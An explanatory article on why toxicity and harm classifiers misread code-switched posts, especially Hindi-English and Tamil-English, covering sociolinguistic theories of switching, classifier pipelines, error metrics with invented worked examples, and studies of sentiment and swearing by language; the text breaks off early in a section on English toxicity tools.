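# Why harm classifiers misread code-switched speech, and whose norms they encode

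## Why people switch languages, and how a classifier scores what they write

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages, or two varieties of one language, in a single conversation or sentence. It is common in bilingual communities, in both writing and speech. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (Sitaram, Chandu and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that about 3.5% of tweets mix languages, most often English with Spanish, French or Portuguese. Not every bilingual community switches often. In *The Social Meaning of Bilingual Talk*, the linguist Peter Auer notes that nearly all Luxembourgers speak Luxembourgish and French but rarely switch between them.

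A harm classifier is a program that scores text for toxicity, abuse or hate. Social media companies use classifiers to decide which posts to remove, hide or send to a human moderator. Chatbot developers use them as guardrails to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. When text mixes languages, classifiers often flag harmless posts and miss abusive ones. This is partly because mixed-language sentences are scarce in the data from which most language software learns. The problem is also social, because a person's reason for switching languages can determine whether a remark is an insult or a joke. Multilingual models often treat switching as noise when it is a deliberate choice, according to *Modeling Topics and Sociolinguistic Variation in Code-Switched Discourse* (2025).

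### Switching, borrowing and creoles

Much later work on code-switching starts from the American linguist John Gumperz's definition, which describes passages from two "grammatical systems or subsystems" side by side in one exchange. Nilep (2006) points out in *“Code Switching” in Sociocultural Linguistics* that this wording can include dialects as well as separate languages. Language technology researchers often call the same thing "code-mixing".

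Borrowing a word is different from switching languages. A Hindi speaker who says *jo wo accha ticar hota* ("anyone who is a good teacher") uses a word of English origin, but Gumperz observed in *Discourse Strategies* (1982) that *ticar* follows Hindi rules for number and gender, so it is grammatically a Hindi word. Poplack and Dion (2012), in *Myths and facts about loanword development*, followed English-origin items in Quebec French over 61 years. They found that speakers borrowed single English words but switched languages for longer stretches, treating the two differently on all five linguistic tests. Switches did not gradually become loanwords, and few of the English items lasted.

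Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues (2023) caution in *A Survey of Code-switching* that a lone foreign word is hard to classify as a switch or a loanword without looking at how it fits the grammar around it. A person needs to know only one word of Spanish to say "This is a good *baile*!" (a good dance party). A bilingual child who says of her teacher *Echte Name-si Christa* ("her real name is Christa") has put a Turkish possessive ending on a German noun, which requires knowing a good deal of both grammars. Software that tags each word by language will probably count *baile* as a switch too, so a collection of "code-mixed" posts can contain many sentences that a linguist would call plain English or plain Hindi with a loanword.

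When one language supplies the grammatical frame of a mixed sentence and another supplies inserted words, linguists call the first the matrix language and the second the embedded language. These terms fit the *baile* sentence well, but not "I love Horlicks *maar hierś niks*" ("but there's nothing there"), which has one clause in English and one in Afrikaans. Doğruöz and colleagues report that the matrix-language model dominates computational work, although many linguists dispute it. They also report that different methods of identifying the matrix language agree reliably only on simple insertions.

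A creole is a language with native speakers and its own grammar that grew out of contact between older languages. Someone who writes an e-mail in English and signs off in Jamaican Creole is code-switching, but someone who speaks only Creole throughout is not. Sitaram and colleagues distinguish code-switching by the speakers' fluency in each language and their choice not to stay within one. This distinction is harder to apply in communities where a mixture has become the everyday language, because a stable mixed language and a series of deliberate switches can look identical in writing.

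### What speakers do by switching

Early writers tended to see frequent switching as a failing. Uriel Weinreich, whose *Languages in Contact* (1953) helped found the field, speculated that habitual switchers had grown up with adults who spoke to them indiscriminately in both languages. In 1972 Jan-Petter Blom and Gumperz changed the question with a study of Hemnesberget, a Norwegian settlement of about 1,300 people who used both a local dialect, Ranamål, and the standard variety, Bokmål.

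Blom and Gumperz described two ways a switch could carry meaning. In situational switching, the variety changes when the social event changes. Teachers in the village of Hemnesberget reported that they lectured in Bokmål, the standard, and moved to Ranamål, the local dialect, when they wanted open discussion. In metaphorical switching, the event stays the same, but the other variety brings in associations from other settings. A clerk and a resident at the local administration office might greet each other in dialect and then do their business in the standard; the dialect evoked other occasions when they had met as neighbours. The evidence for this account was thin. Maehlum (1996), in *Codeswitching in Hemnesberget*, disputed that the village had two separate codes, and Nilep notes that Blom and Gumperz gave little detail of actual talk.

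Gumperz himself later relaxed the scheme. By 1982 he wrote of "conversational" switching and listed six common functions of it, a list he called incomplete:

- **Quotation.** Someone telling a story in Hindi might give the bank manager's line in English, because the manager spoke English.
- **Choosing an addressee.** At a table where the talk is in English, a change to Tamil can single out the grandmother.
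- **Interjection.** A Spanish sentence may end in "you know".
- **Reiteration**, for emphasis or clarity. A father in India told his small son, who was wavering down a train corridor, "Keep straight. *Sidha jao*", which says the same thing twice.
- **Qualifying a message.** A speaker states the main point in one language and adds the condition or afterthought in the other.
- **Personal involvement or distance.** An employee might report the company's decision in English and her own disappointment in Hindi.

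Gumperz played the father's words to Hindi speakers in both language orders and asked whether the direction of the switch mattered. They agreed that it did. Switching into Hindi, the home language, sounded like a personal appeal, while switching into English sounded more like a warning or a mild threat. Both versions contain the same words, so the difference came entirely from the order of the languages. In *On the Meaning of Conversational Code-Switching*, Auer (1984) criticised this method because the interviewer supplied the categories and the listeners only agreed to them. Speakers also find it hard to report their own switching. Some of the people Gumperz recorded denied that they switched. After hearing the tapes, they promised to stop, but they kept switching.

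Carol Myers-Scotton, who worked mainly on East Africa, gave the most systematic account of why people switch languages. In her markedness model, each language in a community stands for a set of rights and obligations between the people talking. The expected language for an occasion is the unmarked choice, and using it confirms the relationship that everyone assumes. An unexpected language is a marked choice, and using it proposes a different relationship. When nobody is sure which language to expect, speakers may try one and then another. Her best-known example takes place on a Nairobi bus, where Swahili was the unmarked choice. A passenger who had overpaid asked for his change in Swahili, and the conductor promised it. The passenger then said in English, "I am nearing my destination." English stood for education and rank. The conductor refused the lower position by replying in English too,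 asking whether the passenger thought he would run away with the money. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of conversational AI and speakers of four languages, draws on the model and adds that a dominant or institutional language can be the unmarked choice even where it is nobody's mother tongue.

Auer objected to Gumperz and Myers-Scotton because they both treat the situation as a setting that exists first and then gives each language its meaning. In his view, people remake the situation with every turn they take, so there is no firm line between situational and metaphorical switching, and a switch gets its meaning largely from its place in the exchange. His evidence came from the children of Italian migrant workers in Konstanz, in southern Germany. A boy named Niccolò stood below his friend Rocco's window and called up in Italian to ask whether Rocco could come down. After four seconds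 without an answer, Niccolò asked again in German, and Rocco answered in German. The change of language marks a second try after the first failed, and this explanation does not require German to "mean" authority or formality.

Critics have pointed out that this argument excludes much social knowledge if the analyst may use only what is visible in the transcript. Auer himself uses such knowledge in a later essay to explain why a shop assistant in Moldova switches to Russian as soon as one customer does. People there generally preferred Russian in public, which a researcher learns from fieldwork and cannot tell from the conversation alone. The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. A reader needs both the preceding turn and some knowledge of the community, and a moderation system that receives one post at a time may have neither.

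Translanguaging, an approach with a large following in bilingual education, is the most radical view. Its proponents hold that "English" and "Spanish" are social categories and that a bilingual person draws on one repertoire rather than two separate systems. On this view, a student in the United States who says *los teachers me hicieron flunk the class* has not crossed from one language to another in her own mind. Opponents reply that bilinguals switch at some points in a sentence and avoid others, which suggests that they keep some grammatical knowledge separate by language. The dispute is unsettled, but it matters for software design. A system that first identifies a text's language and then sends it to an English or a Spanish classifier is built on the division that proponents of translanguaging reject, and neither classifier would suit the student's sentence.

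None of these accounts gives a fixed list of functions that a programmer could copy. Nilep calls any finite list more or less arbitrary, since one turn at talk can have several effects. *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025), a study of Koreans practising spoken English with a language model, identified 13 functions in six groups, and annotators could assign more than one to the same switch. Two annotators who independently labelled a tenth of the data reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.769, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People can therefore label functions fairly consistently, provided they can see the whole conversation.

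### From a post to a flag

Developers of harm classifiers begin by collecting posts. Abuse is rare in a random sample, so they often search for slurs and other keywords, which skews the collection towards abuse that uses familiar words and spellings. Text that mixes languages tends to be left out at this stage. Sitaram and colleagues observe that people who build resources for a single language take considerable care to exclude foreign words.

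Annotators then read the posts and label them harmful or harmless. Usually several people judge each post, and the majority answer becomes the gold label, which developers treat as correct when they train and test the classifier. An annotator who cannot read one of the two languages, or whose sense of rudeness differs from the writer's, will mislabel some posts, and people who use the labels later cannot see these errors. This is one way harmless posts in African American English get labeled toxic.

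Next, software cuts the text into subwords. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of pieces or more, which its developers derive from the most frequent character sequences in a large body of text. Common words stay whole and rare ones are split. The Hindi word for "not" has one standard spelling in its own script, but people typing it in Latin letters write *nahi*, *nahin*, *nhi* or *nai*. A vocabulary built mostly on English may keep one of these whole and split another into fragments such as *nah* and *in*, which also occur in English. What the model learns about one spelling then carries over only partly to the others. Some romanized Hindi words are also spelled like English words, such as *main* ("I"), *hum* ("we") and *the* ("were"). A model trained on plenty of Hindi-English text can use the neighbouring words to tell which is meant. One trained mainly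 on English is less able to do this, and it may receive a swear word in an unusual spelling as several harmless syllables.

The model converts the pieces into numbers and combines them into a score, usually between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until the scores are close to the gold labels. Any feature that correlates with the labels in the training data can end up influencing the score. Hate speech often names the groups it attacks, so models learn to treat those names as signs of toxicity and give higher toxicity scores to neutral or anti-racist posts that mention them, as *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) explains.

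In a newer approach, developers give a general-purpose language model a written policy and ask for a verdict, instead of training a special classifier. *Jagged Judges* (2026) prompts models to answer "toxic" or "not toxic", or to give a rating from 1 to 5. Under its policy, direct quotes for analysis are not inherently toxic, and the judge should weigh intent and likely effect. The policy draws the right distinction, but that doesn't guarantee a model can apply it to a sentence that is half Tamil.

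The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, above which the system acts. If a company sets the threshold at 0.7, the system flags a post scoring 0.71 but not one scoring 0.69. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent posts.

What the score measures depends on what annotators were looking for, and the usual terms overlap. Toxicity, the broadest term, covers rude, disrespectful or hostile language likely to drive people out of a discussion, whether or not it has a target. Abuse is hostile language aimed at a person or group. Hate speech attacks people because of a protected characteristic such as religion, caste, ethnicity, gender or sexuality. Calling a neighbour an idiot is abuse, but it is not hate speech. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which documents a Singaporean classifier, matches another test set to the classifier's own categories. It puts derogatory statements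 and threats under hate, and assigns no category to abuse of targets without protected status. Whether flagging a sentence is a false positive can therefore depend on the definition used.

### Counting the errors

Every decision falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a harmful post that the system flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful post that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless post that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless post that it leaves alone. The standard measures follow from these counts:

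- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that the system flags.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of harmful posts that it misses.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful posts that it catches, or 1 minus the false negative rate.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

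The term "false positive rate" is used in different ways, which can mislead readers. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports a "false-positive rate" of 3.5% because 7 of 200 conversations that a language model had called toxic were harmless. That is the share of flags that were wrong, whereas the standard false positive rate is the share of all harmless conversations that were flagged.

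As an example with invented numbers, suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, 9,000 in English and 1,000 in a mixture of Hindi and English. In each group, one post in ten is harmful, and the platform applies the same classifier threshold of 0.7 to every post.

| | English posts | Mixed posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (TP) | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Harmful, missed (FN) | 180 | 40 | 220 |
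| Harmless, flagged (FP) | 405 | 90 | 495 |
| Harmless, left alone (TN) | 7,695 | 810 | 8,505 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| F1 for the harmful class | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The same rule applies to everyone, yet both error rates are twice as high for mixed posts. This barely affects the overall error rates because few posts are mixed. A flag is also less likely to be correct on a mixed post, since 64% of flagged English posts are harmful, compared with 40% of flagged mixed posts.

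A separate threshold for mixed posts would only partly help, because the scores for mixed text separate harmful from harmless posts less well, and no threshold can change that. For example, raising the threshold to 0.8 might halve the false positives among mixed posts to 45, which would bring their false positive rate down to the English rate of 5%. But if it also let 15 more harmful posts through, the false negative rate would rise from 40% to 55%.

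F1 changes with the share of harmful posts in the test set, even when the classifier behaves identically. If half the test set were harmful, the English error rates above would give an F1 of 0.86 instead of 0.71. Researchers also average F1 in different ways. Macro-F1 gives the F1 of each class equal weight, while weighted F1 weights them by class size, as *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) explains in a note on its tables. For the mixed posts, a paper could report an F1 of 0.48 on the harmful class, a macro-F1 of 0.70, or a weighted F1 of 0.88.

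The table compares kinds of text, not speakers. Suppose two people each write 200 harmless posts, which are wrongly flagged at the invented rates above. One writes only in English and has 10 posts flagged, a rate of 5%. The other mixes languages in half her posts and has 15 flagged, 5 English and 10 mixed, a rate of 7.5%. If she mixed languages in only a tenth of her posts, her rate would be 5.5%. So a large gap between kinds of text can produce only a small gap between people if the bilingual speakers rarely switch. There can also be a large gap between people despite a small gap between kinds of text, if bilingual people's English posts contain names, topics or dialect features that raise their scores. To measure error rates by speaker, a researcher has to know who wrote each post, which is impossible with a collection of anonymous posts.

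### Predicted errors

If people switch languages for the reasons linguists describe, some switches should produce classifier errors in a particular direction. The best evidence so far concerns quotation, though only in English. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on pairs of hateful statements and replies that repeated some of the hateful wording in order to oppose it. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 9%. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies when it failed to recognise a quotation and 4.5% when it recognised one. Those models are old now, and even then, prompts that taught the distinction between using words and quoting them reduced the errors. The study did not cover code-switched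 replies, in which someone may repeat abuse in its original language and object to it in another. The classifier then has to connect the quotation to the objection across the switch, often without quotation marks.

Switching languages to soften a message should cause similar trouble. Auer reprints the end of an e-mail between Jamaican students in which the writer says, in English, "I don't want to talk to you again", and signs off in Creole with *Mi gone, ONE*. "ONE" is short for "one love", and it turns the complaint into irony between friends. A classifier with little Creole in its training data can score only the complaint.

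Teasing is harder to score because people can disagree about whether it is harmful. In another of Auer's examples, a Fijian host greets a relative with great formality in Fijian, then tells him to come in and sit down in rough Fiji Hindi, the language of Fijians of Indian descent. Everyone laughs. No classifier would flag "come, sit", and the family would agree. A Fijian of Indian descent might call it mockery and count the missing flag as a false negative. Insults pose the opposite problem, because words that would be abusive from a stranger may be harmless between friends. A classifier that receives only the text must give the same words the same score whether they come from a friend or a stranger, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

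The predictions below are hypotheses. They assume a classifier that scores single posts and learned mostly from English.

| What the switch does | Case likely to go wrong | Predicted error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes someone | A writer repeats abuse in its original language to report or condemn it | False positive | The abusive words are there, and the objection is in another language |
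| Teases within a group | Friends insult each other in a language they share | False positive | The text does not reveal the friendship |
| Softens a message | A harsh English line ends in a friendly phrase from another language | False positive | The softening phrase is rare in training data |
| Expresses feeling | Someone swears in a first language, at nobody | False positive if the swear word is familiar to the model | Swear words and abuse go together in training data |
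| Picks out an addressee | A writer turns to one reader's language to insult that reader | False negative | The insult is in the language with less training data |
| Claims rank or distance | Polite words in a language that puts the reader down | False negative | No single word is hostile |
| Mocks another group | A writer imitates that group's speech | False negative | The ridicule is in the imitation |
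| Repeats for emphasis | The same abuse appears in both languages | Fewer false negatives than in other mixed posts | One half is in the language the model handles better |
| Nothing in particular | Mixing is the writer's normal style | No error due to function | Any extra errors come from spelling, subwords or scarce data |

Harmless posts that mix languages for everyday reasons are a useful comparison for posts that switch languages to quote or tease someone. If classifiers wrongly flag both kinds equally often, then spelling and scarce training data are enough to explain the errors, and the speaker's purpose adds nothing. If classifiers instead score everyday mixed posts about as accurately as English ones, and the errors are concentrated in quotations and jokes, then training on more Hindi or Tamil text could not fix the problem without better information about who is talking to whom.

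## Hindi and Tamil speakers who switch to swear or to express feeling, and what models learn from it

In a web survey of 1,039 multilinguals, the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele found that respondents swore most often in their dominant language (*Blistering barnacles! What language do multilinguals swear in?!*, 2004). They were also more likely to swear in a language if they had started learning it early, used it often, or learned it both in class and outside. In *The emotional force of swearwords and taboo words* (2004), Dewaele reported that such words felt strongest to respondents in their first language, and weaker in each language they learned after it.

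Fluency does not fully explain why multilinguals swear more in their first language. For *“Christ fucking shit merde!” Language Preferences for Swearing Among Maximally Proficient Multilinguals*, Dewaele selected 386 people who rated themselves fully proficient in their first and second languages and used both constantly, and also drew on interviews with 20 similar people. They still reported swearing more in their first language. All of this evidence is self-reported, and Gumperz's recordings had already shown how poorly some bilinguals notice their own switching. Researchers could use Twitter to check the pattern against what people wrote.

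### Praise in English, complaint in Hindi

Rudra, Rijhwani and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Language Preference for Expression of Opinion and Sentiment*, studied 430,000 tweets by about 125,000 users. They collected the tweets between December 2014 and February 2015 from Indian hashtags about sport, films, politics and current events. One program labelled each word as Hindi or English, and others classified each tweet as factual, positive, negative or neutral. Two linguists labelled 1,260 tweets by hand to train and test the tweet classifiers.

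English tweets far outnumbered Hindi ones, partly because English reaches a wider audience, so raw counts of angry tweets would have meant little. The researchers instead compared the share of tweets in each language that were negative. They then repeated the comparison within 3,357 switched tweets, each with at least five consecutive Hindi words and five consecutive English words. The positive shares in the table are calculated from the published ratios.

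| | Negative | Positive | Negative per positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets | 17% | 45% | 0.38 |
| Hindi tweets in Latin letters | 25% | 16% | 1.60 |
| Hindi tweets in Devanagari, the standard script | 17% | 5% | 3.27 |
| English passages in switched tweets | 14% | 41% | 0.34 |
| Hindi passages in switched tweets | 22% | 10% | 2.2 |

The switched tweets are the best evidence here because one person wrote both passages, usually about one subject. When one passage was positive and the other negative, the Hindi passage was the negative one about ten times as often as the English passage. A gap between separate tweets is weaker evidence, since it could arise because people who write mainly in English discuss happier things.

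Most of the contrast, however, comes from bilinguals praising in English rather than complaining in Hindi. English passages were about four times as likely as Hindi ones to be positive, while Hindi passages were about 1.6 times as likely as English ones to be negative. Topic also matters. In tweets about films, collected through hashtags such as #BlockbusterMSG, even romanized Hindi was positive nearly twice as often as negative. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people were no more likely to use Hindi for an opinion than for a plain fact.

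Swearing showed the sharpest split. In the switched tweets, over 90% of the swear words were in the Hindi passages.

The sentiment figures should be treated as approximate, because the sentiment classifiers were right only 61.5% to 64.4% of the time. Each language had its own classifier, so if the Hindi one leaned towards "negative", it would have produced part of the gap by itself. Both classifiers also took swear words as an input, so a friendly tweet with a Hindi swear word in it was more likely to count as negative. The finding about sentiment is therefore not independent of the finding about swearing. The researchers ran no significance tests, because the labels contained too many errors for the tests to be valid. They also treated Hindi as the first language of these users, although many Indians who tweet in Hindi and English grew up speaking something else.

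*Identifying and Analyzing Different Aspects of English-Hindi Code-Switching in Twitter*, a follow-up by Rudra, Sharma and colleagues, found a smaller effect in the same direction. About 10% of code-switched tweets moved between positive and negative sentiment, three to four times the rate in comparable single-language tweets, and the preference for Hindi in expressing negative sentiment was about two to one.

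Another study by members of the same group, *I may talk in English but gaali toh Hindi mein hi denge* ("I may talk in English, but I'll do my swearing in Hindi"), looked at tweets that contained swear words (Grover, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017). According to Doğruöz and colleagues' summary, Hindi was the preferred language for swearing, and the wish to swear may itself prompt a switch into Hindi, but women swore in English more often than in Hindi. The researchers matched tweets against lists of swear words and guessed each user's gender from the username. Zhou and Fu (2025) point out in *Stylometric characteristics of code-switched offensive language in social media* that a word list cannot separate an insult from an innocent use of a word such as "pig" or "die". The gender difference is still a useful warning, since a rule that holds for Hindi-English bilinguals on average can be wrong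 for women.

### A weaker pattern in Tamil

*EnTaCs* (Bontempo, 2026) tested the idea on a different language pair. It used DravidianCodeMix, a public collection of YouTube comments that people had already labelled for sentiment, so it avoided the unreliable sentiment classifiers of the Twitter work. Excluding comments with Tamil script or no clear sentiment left 28,205.

| Sentiment | Comments | English words | Tamil words | Switches per comment |
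|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 19,871 | 34.3% | 61.7% | 1.99 |
| Mixed | 3,855 | 28.5% | 67.4% | 2.50 |
| Negative | 4,479 | 24.8% | 72.1% | 2.00 |

The difference is in the same direction as the Hindi result and is statistically significant with this many comments, but it is small. Sentiment explained only 1% to 2% of the variance in how much English a comment contained. Positive comments averaged 9.5 percentage points more English than negative ones, but the standard deviation among comments with the same sentiment was about 25 points. If the shares followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen positive comment would contain more English than a randomly chosen negative one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

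The language labels are a further weakness. No suitable training data existed for romanized Tamil mixed with English, so a single annotator, who was not proficient in Tamil, labelled about 3,500 words by hand, and Bontempo trained a model on them to label the rest. On held-out text the model reached an F1 of 0.93 for English words but only 0.64 for Tamil ones. Some words, such as *mass*, are spelled the same in both languages, and the annotator could not always tell from context which was meant. Random labelling errors would tend to hide a real difference, but errors that are more common in positive comments could create a false one, for instance if commenters like to praise things with English loanwords that are now ordinary Tamil.

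Bontempo attributes the pattern to the prestige of English and the emotional weight of Tamil. Similarly, Rudra and colleagues suggested that Indians might prefer English for positive remarks because it is a language of aspiration. Neither dataset is enough to test these explanations, because nobody asked the writers why they chose a language, and the Tamil study did not compare comments by the same person.

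The pattern may not hold for other pairs of languages. Zhou and Fu collected Chinese-English tweets about COVID-19 and confirmed 377 of them as offensive. In these tweets, words expressing anger made up 6.7% of the English passages and 2.1% of the Chinese ones, although Chinese was probably the first language of many of the writers. One explanation is that taboo words feel weaker in a second language, which makes them easier to use on other people. Another is that Zhou and Fu searched with a list of 1,415 English offensive terms and 274 Chinese ones, so they were more likely to find a tweet if its abuse was in English.

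### What emotion classifiers pick up

A statistical tendency in how people write also appears in the text that models learn from. In *Sociolinguistically Informed Interpretability*, Tatariya, Lent and colleagues (2024) asked whether emotion classifiers had learned this one. They trained three language models on 14,000 Hindi-English tweets labelled as joy, sadness, fear, surprise, disgust, anger or none of these, then examined the models' predictions on 1,000 other tweets.

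To see which words drove a prediction, they used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a method from 2016. LIME works with any classifier, because it needs only the text that goes in and the score that comes out:

1. It makes many copies of a post and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for the label in question, for example anger.
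3. It fits a linear formula to those scores: score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ. Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy kept word i and 0 if it did not. Copies closer to the original post count for more in the fit.
4. It reports the weight wᵢ as the score of word i. A positive weight means that the word pushed the classifier towards the label, and a negative weight means that it pushed the other way.

By this measure, English words contributed most to the models' predictions of joy, and Hindi words to their predictions of anger. Four of the ten words that contributed most to predictions of a negative emotion were Hindi swear words, but the top word was English.

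One of the three models, IndicBERT, had no romanized Hindi in its original training data but still showed the link between Hindi and anger. It probably learned the link from the 14,000 labelled tweets, so developers can unintentionally introduce such a link at the last stage of training.

The errors followed the same pattern. Hindi made up 44% of the tokens (words, punctuation marks and emojis) in joyful posts that the models got wrong, compared with 29% in those they got right. Tatariya and colleagues give a typical happy example in their slides: *Apun ka naam aa giya akhbaar mein too much happy uff!*, meaning "My name was in the newspaper. I'm so happy!" The writer tells the news in Hindi and names the feeling in English. Someone who wrote it all in Hindi would be just as happy, but the post would lack the English words that the models associate with joy.

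LIME cannot show how much of this is due to the language and how much to the particular words. A Hindi insult may get a high anger score because it is an insult, and Hindi will then seem to signal anger only because people use it for their insults. To separate the two, a researcher would have to translate a neutral sentence from English into Hindi and check whether the anger score rises.

LIME's linear formula also hides the way words combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives the two-word post *wow gaali* ("wow, a curse") an anger score of 0.3. It gives *gaali* alone 0.7, *wow* alone 0.1, and an empty post 0.1. If all four versions counted equally, LIME would give *gaali* a weight of +0.4 and *wow* a weight of −0.2. But *wow* has no effect by itself and lowers the score by 0.4 when *gaali* is next to it. A real tweet in the study depends on this kind of combination.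 It starts in English with "Wow dear I am proud of you" and then, in Hindi, congratulates the reader on some eloquent cursing. LIME's weights can also change from one run to the next because the deletions are random, and the copies are broken sentences unlike those the classifier was trained on.

The effect is also small. Tatariya and colleagues report tiny p-values for joy and anger, but in a sample of 20,835 tokens even a slight difference can produce them. In angry posts that the models classified correctly, 65% of all tokens were Hindi, as were 68% of the tokens that pushed towards the predicted label, so Hindi words counted towards anger only a little more often than expected from their share of the text. In correctly classified joyful posts, English made up 44% of all tokens and 48% of those that pushed towards the predicted label.

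The models rarely mistook a positive emotion for a negative one, or the reverse. Tatariya and colleagues found 15 cases in which negative-sounding Hindi words led a model to label joy as a negative emotion, or positive-sounding English words led it to label anger as a positive one. Their figures imply that each model misclassified roughly a third of the joyful posts, or about 100, if correctly and incorrectly classified posts were similar in length. Most mistakes were less extreme, such as labelling anger as disgust or detecting no emotion.

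### Counting switches to find hate

In *Code-switching patterns can be an effective route to improve performance*, Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2020) gave classifiers nine numbers describing how each tweet alternated between Hindi and English. They hoped the pattern would help identify humour, sarcasm and hate.

The worked example is *koi to pray karo mere liye bhi*, "somebody pray for me too". Of its seven words, only *pray* is English. The method counts the Hindi words before each English word and the English words before each Hindi word. All other positions get a zero.

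| | koi | to | pray | karo | mere | liye | bhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Hindi | Hindi | English | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi |
| Hindi words before an English word | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English words before a Hindi word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nine features follow from this table:

- one switch from English to Hindi, one from Hindi to English, and two switches in total;
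- an English share of 1/7 and a Hindi share of 6/7;
- for the row of Hindi counts, a mean of 2/7 and a standard deviation of 0.70 (the paper prints 0.69);
- for the row of English counts, a mean of 4/7 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

None of these numbers depends on what the words mean. The invented insult *tum log trash ho mere liye bas* ("you people are just trash to me") also has seven words with English in third place, so it gets the same nine numbers as the request for prayer. The features could help only if hateful writers switched languages in a noticeably different way from everyone else.

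In a collection of 4,575 tweets, 1,661 of them labelled "hateful", the hateful tweets did not switch between Hindi and English more often than the others. Of the tweets with an English word inside a Hindi passage, 36% were hateful, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between this kind of switching and hate was −0.04, so it explained less than 0.2% of the variance. Hateful tweets averaged 1.49 switches and the others 1.54. These averages are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports an overall average of 4.34 for the same collection, and the overall average should fall between the two.

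Bansal and colleagues report a 17.7% improvement in hate detection, from a macro-F1 of 33.60 to 39.54. Most of that came from replacing the original classifier with a neural network, which scored 38.78 without any code-switching features. Those features added 0.76 points to the network and 1.13 points to the older classifier. All four scores are poor, since a program that called every tweet in this collection harmless would score about 38.9 by the usual definition of macro-F1.

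A more recent test by Zhou and Fu appears much more favourable. When they added a set of stylistic features to mBERT, a multilingual language model, its F1 on offensive Chinese-English tweets rose from 26% to 74%. But the set included exclamation marks, web links, readability, and counts of angry and sad words as well as switching, and they did not report what the switching features contributed alone. The starting point was also very low, since mBERT without the features was right only 52% of the time. In a simpler model based on words and word pairs, the same features raised F1 from 46% to 54%. Offensive tweets switched slightly more often within sentences, at 17 switches per thousand words compared with 14.

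### From negative feeling to a toxicity flag

A classifier that links Hindi with anger has learned a pattern that is true of tweets on average, but it does harm when it applies that pattern to individuals. A woman who writes cheerful messages in Hindi gets a higher harm score because other people swear in it, which economists call statistical discrimination. This probably hurts people with little English the most. Well-educated bilinguals created the pattern by often sharing their good news in English, while someone who speaks mostly Hindi has to use Hindi for good and bad news alike.

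Negative feeling is less closely linked to abuse than Hindi is to negative feeling. A complaint about a train delay, for example, is negative but harms nobody. Swearing also has many uses. *Youth discourse in multilingual Mauritius* (Auckle, 2017) found that playfulness encouraged slang and code-switching together in face-to-face talk among young Mauritians. *‘Bad’ Indian English on Reddit* documents extensive multilingual swearing on two large Indian news and discussion forums. For *Gaali cultures*, Udupa did fieldwork in Mumbai and Bangalore in 2013 and 2014, shortly before Rudra and colleagues collected their tweets. The paper describes trading abuse on Twitter as a way for young, urban, middle-class Indians to take part in politics. Some of those exchanges were surely abusive by any definition, but a moderator would have to read them to know which ones, and couldn't tell from the presence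 of Hindi.

In the switched tweets that Rudra and colleagues studied, 22% of Hindi passages and 14% of English ones were negative, so the odds of negativity were about 1.7 times as high in Hindi. As a rough estimate of the penalty this could create, suppose a toxicity classifier treated all negativity as harm and multiplied the odds by 1.7 whenever a post was in Hindi. A post that would score 0.10 in English would score 0.16 in Hindi, still below any sensible threshold, but one that would score 0.60 would rise to 0.72 and cross a threshold of 0.7. At that threshold, the classifier would newly flag only posts that would score between about 0.58 and 0.70 in English, and these are likely to be heated arguments, dark jokes and friendly swearing.

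The penalty could matter a good deal for posts in that range, and a model may exaggerate a tendency it has learned. But the calculation makes generous assumptions. If a classifier can use the meaning of the Hindi words, the fact that they are Hindi adds little information. Sentiment was very weakly related to language in the Tamil comments, and hate was almost unrelated to switching in Bansal's tweets. These links should have been much stronger if emotional associations were the main reason classifiers make mistakes on mixed text.

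This explanation also cannot account for the abuse in Hindi that classifiers miss. A penalty on Hindi raises scores, so it can produce only false positives, and it should make Hindi abuse especially easy to catch. The simplest explanation for the missed abuse is vocabulary. A toxicity scorer trained on English, such as the open-source program Detoxify, may never have had the chance to learn that a romanized Hindi slur is a slur.

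## English toxicity tools applied to Hindi-English posts

Developers often run Hindi-English posts through an English toxicity scorer and pass the scores to a second model as extra evidence. Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, measured when such scores are reliable. They compared three sources of evidence, mainly on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that people usually type in Latin letters.

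Detoxify, the English scorer, is an open-source model that the company Unitary released in 2020. It gives each post six scores between 0 and 1, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. The second source is a public abuse classifier for Indian languages and code-mixed text (the "Indic model" below), which gives a single score. The third is a fixed list of rules that checks for violent threats, references to sexual violence, attacks aimed at "you" or at a group, and extreme slurs. Each of these four categories adds 0.25 to the score, so a post with a violent threat and an extreme slur scores 0.5.

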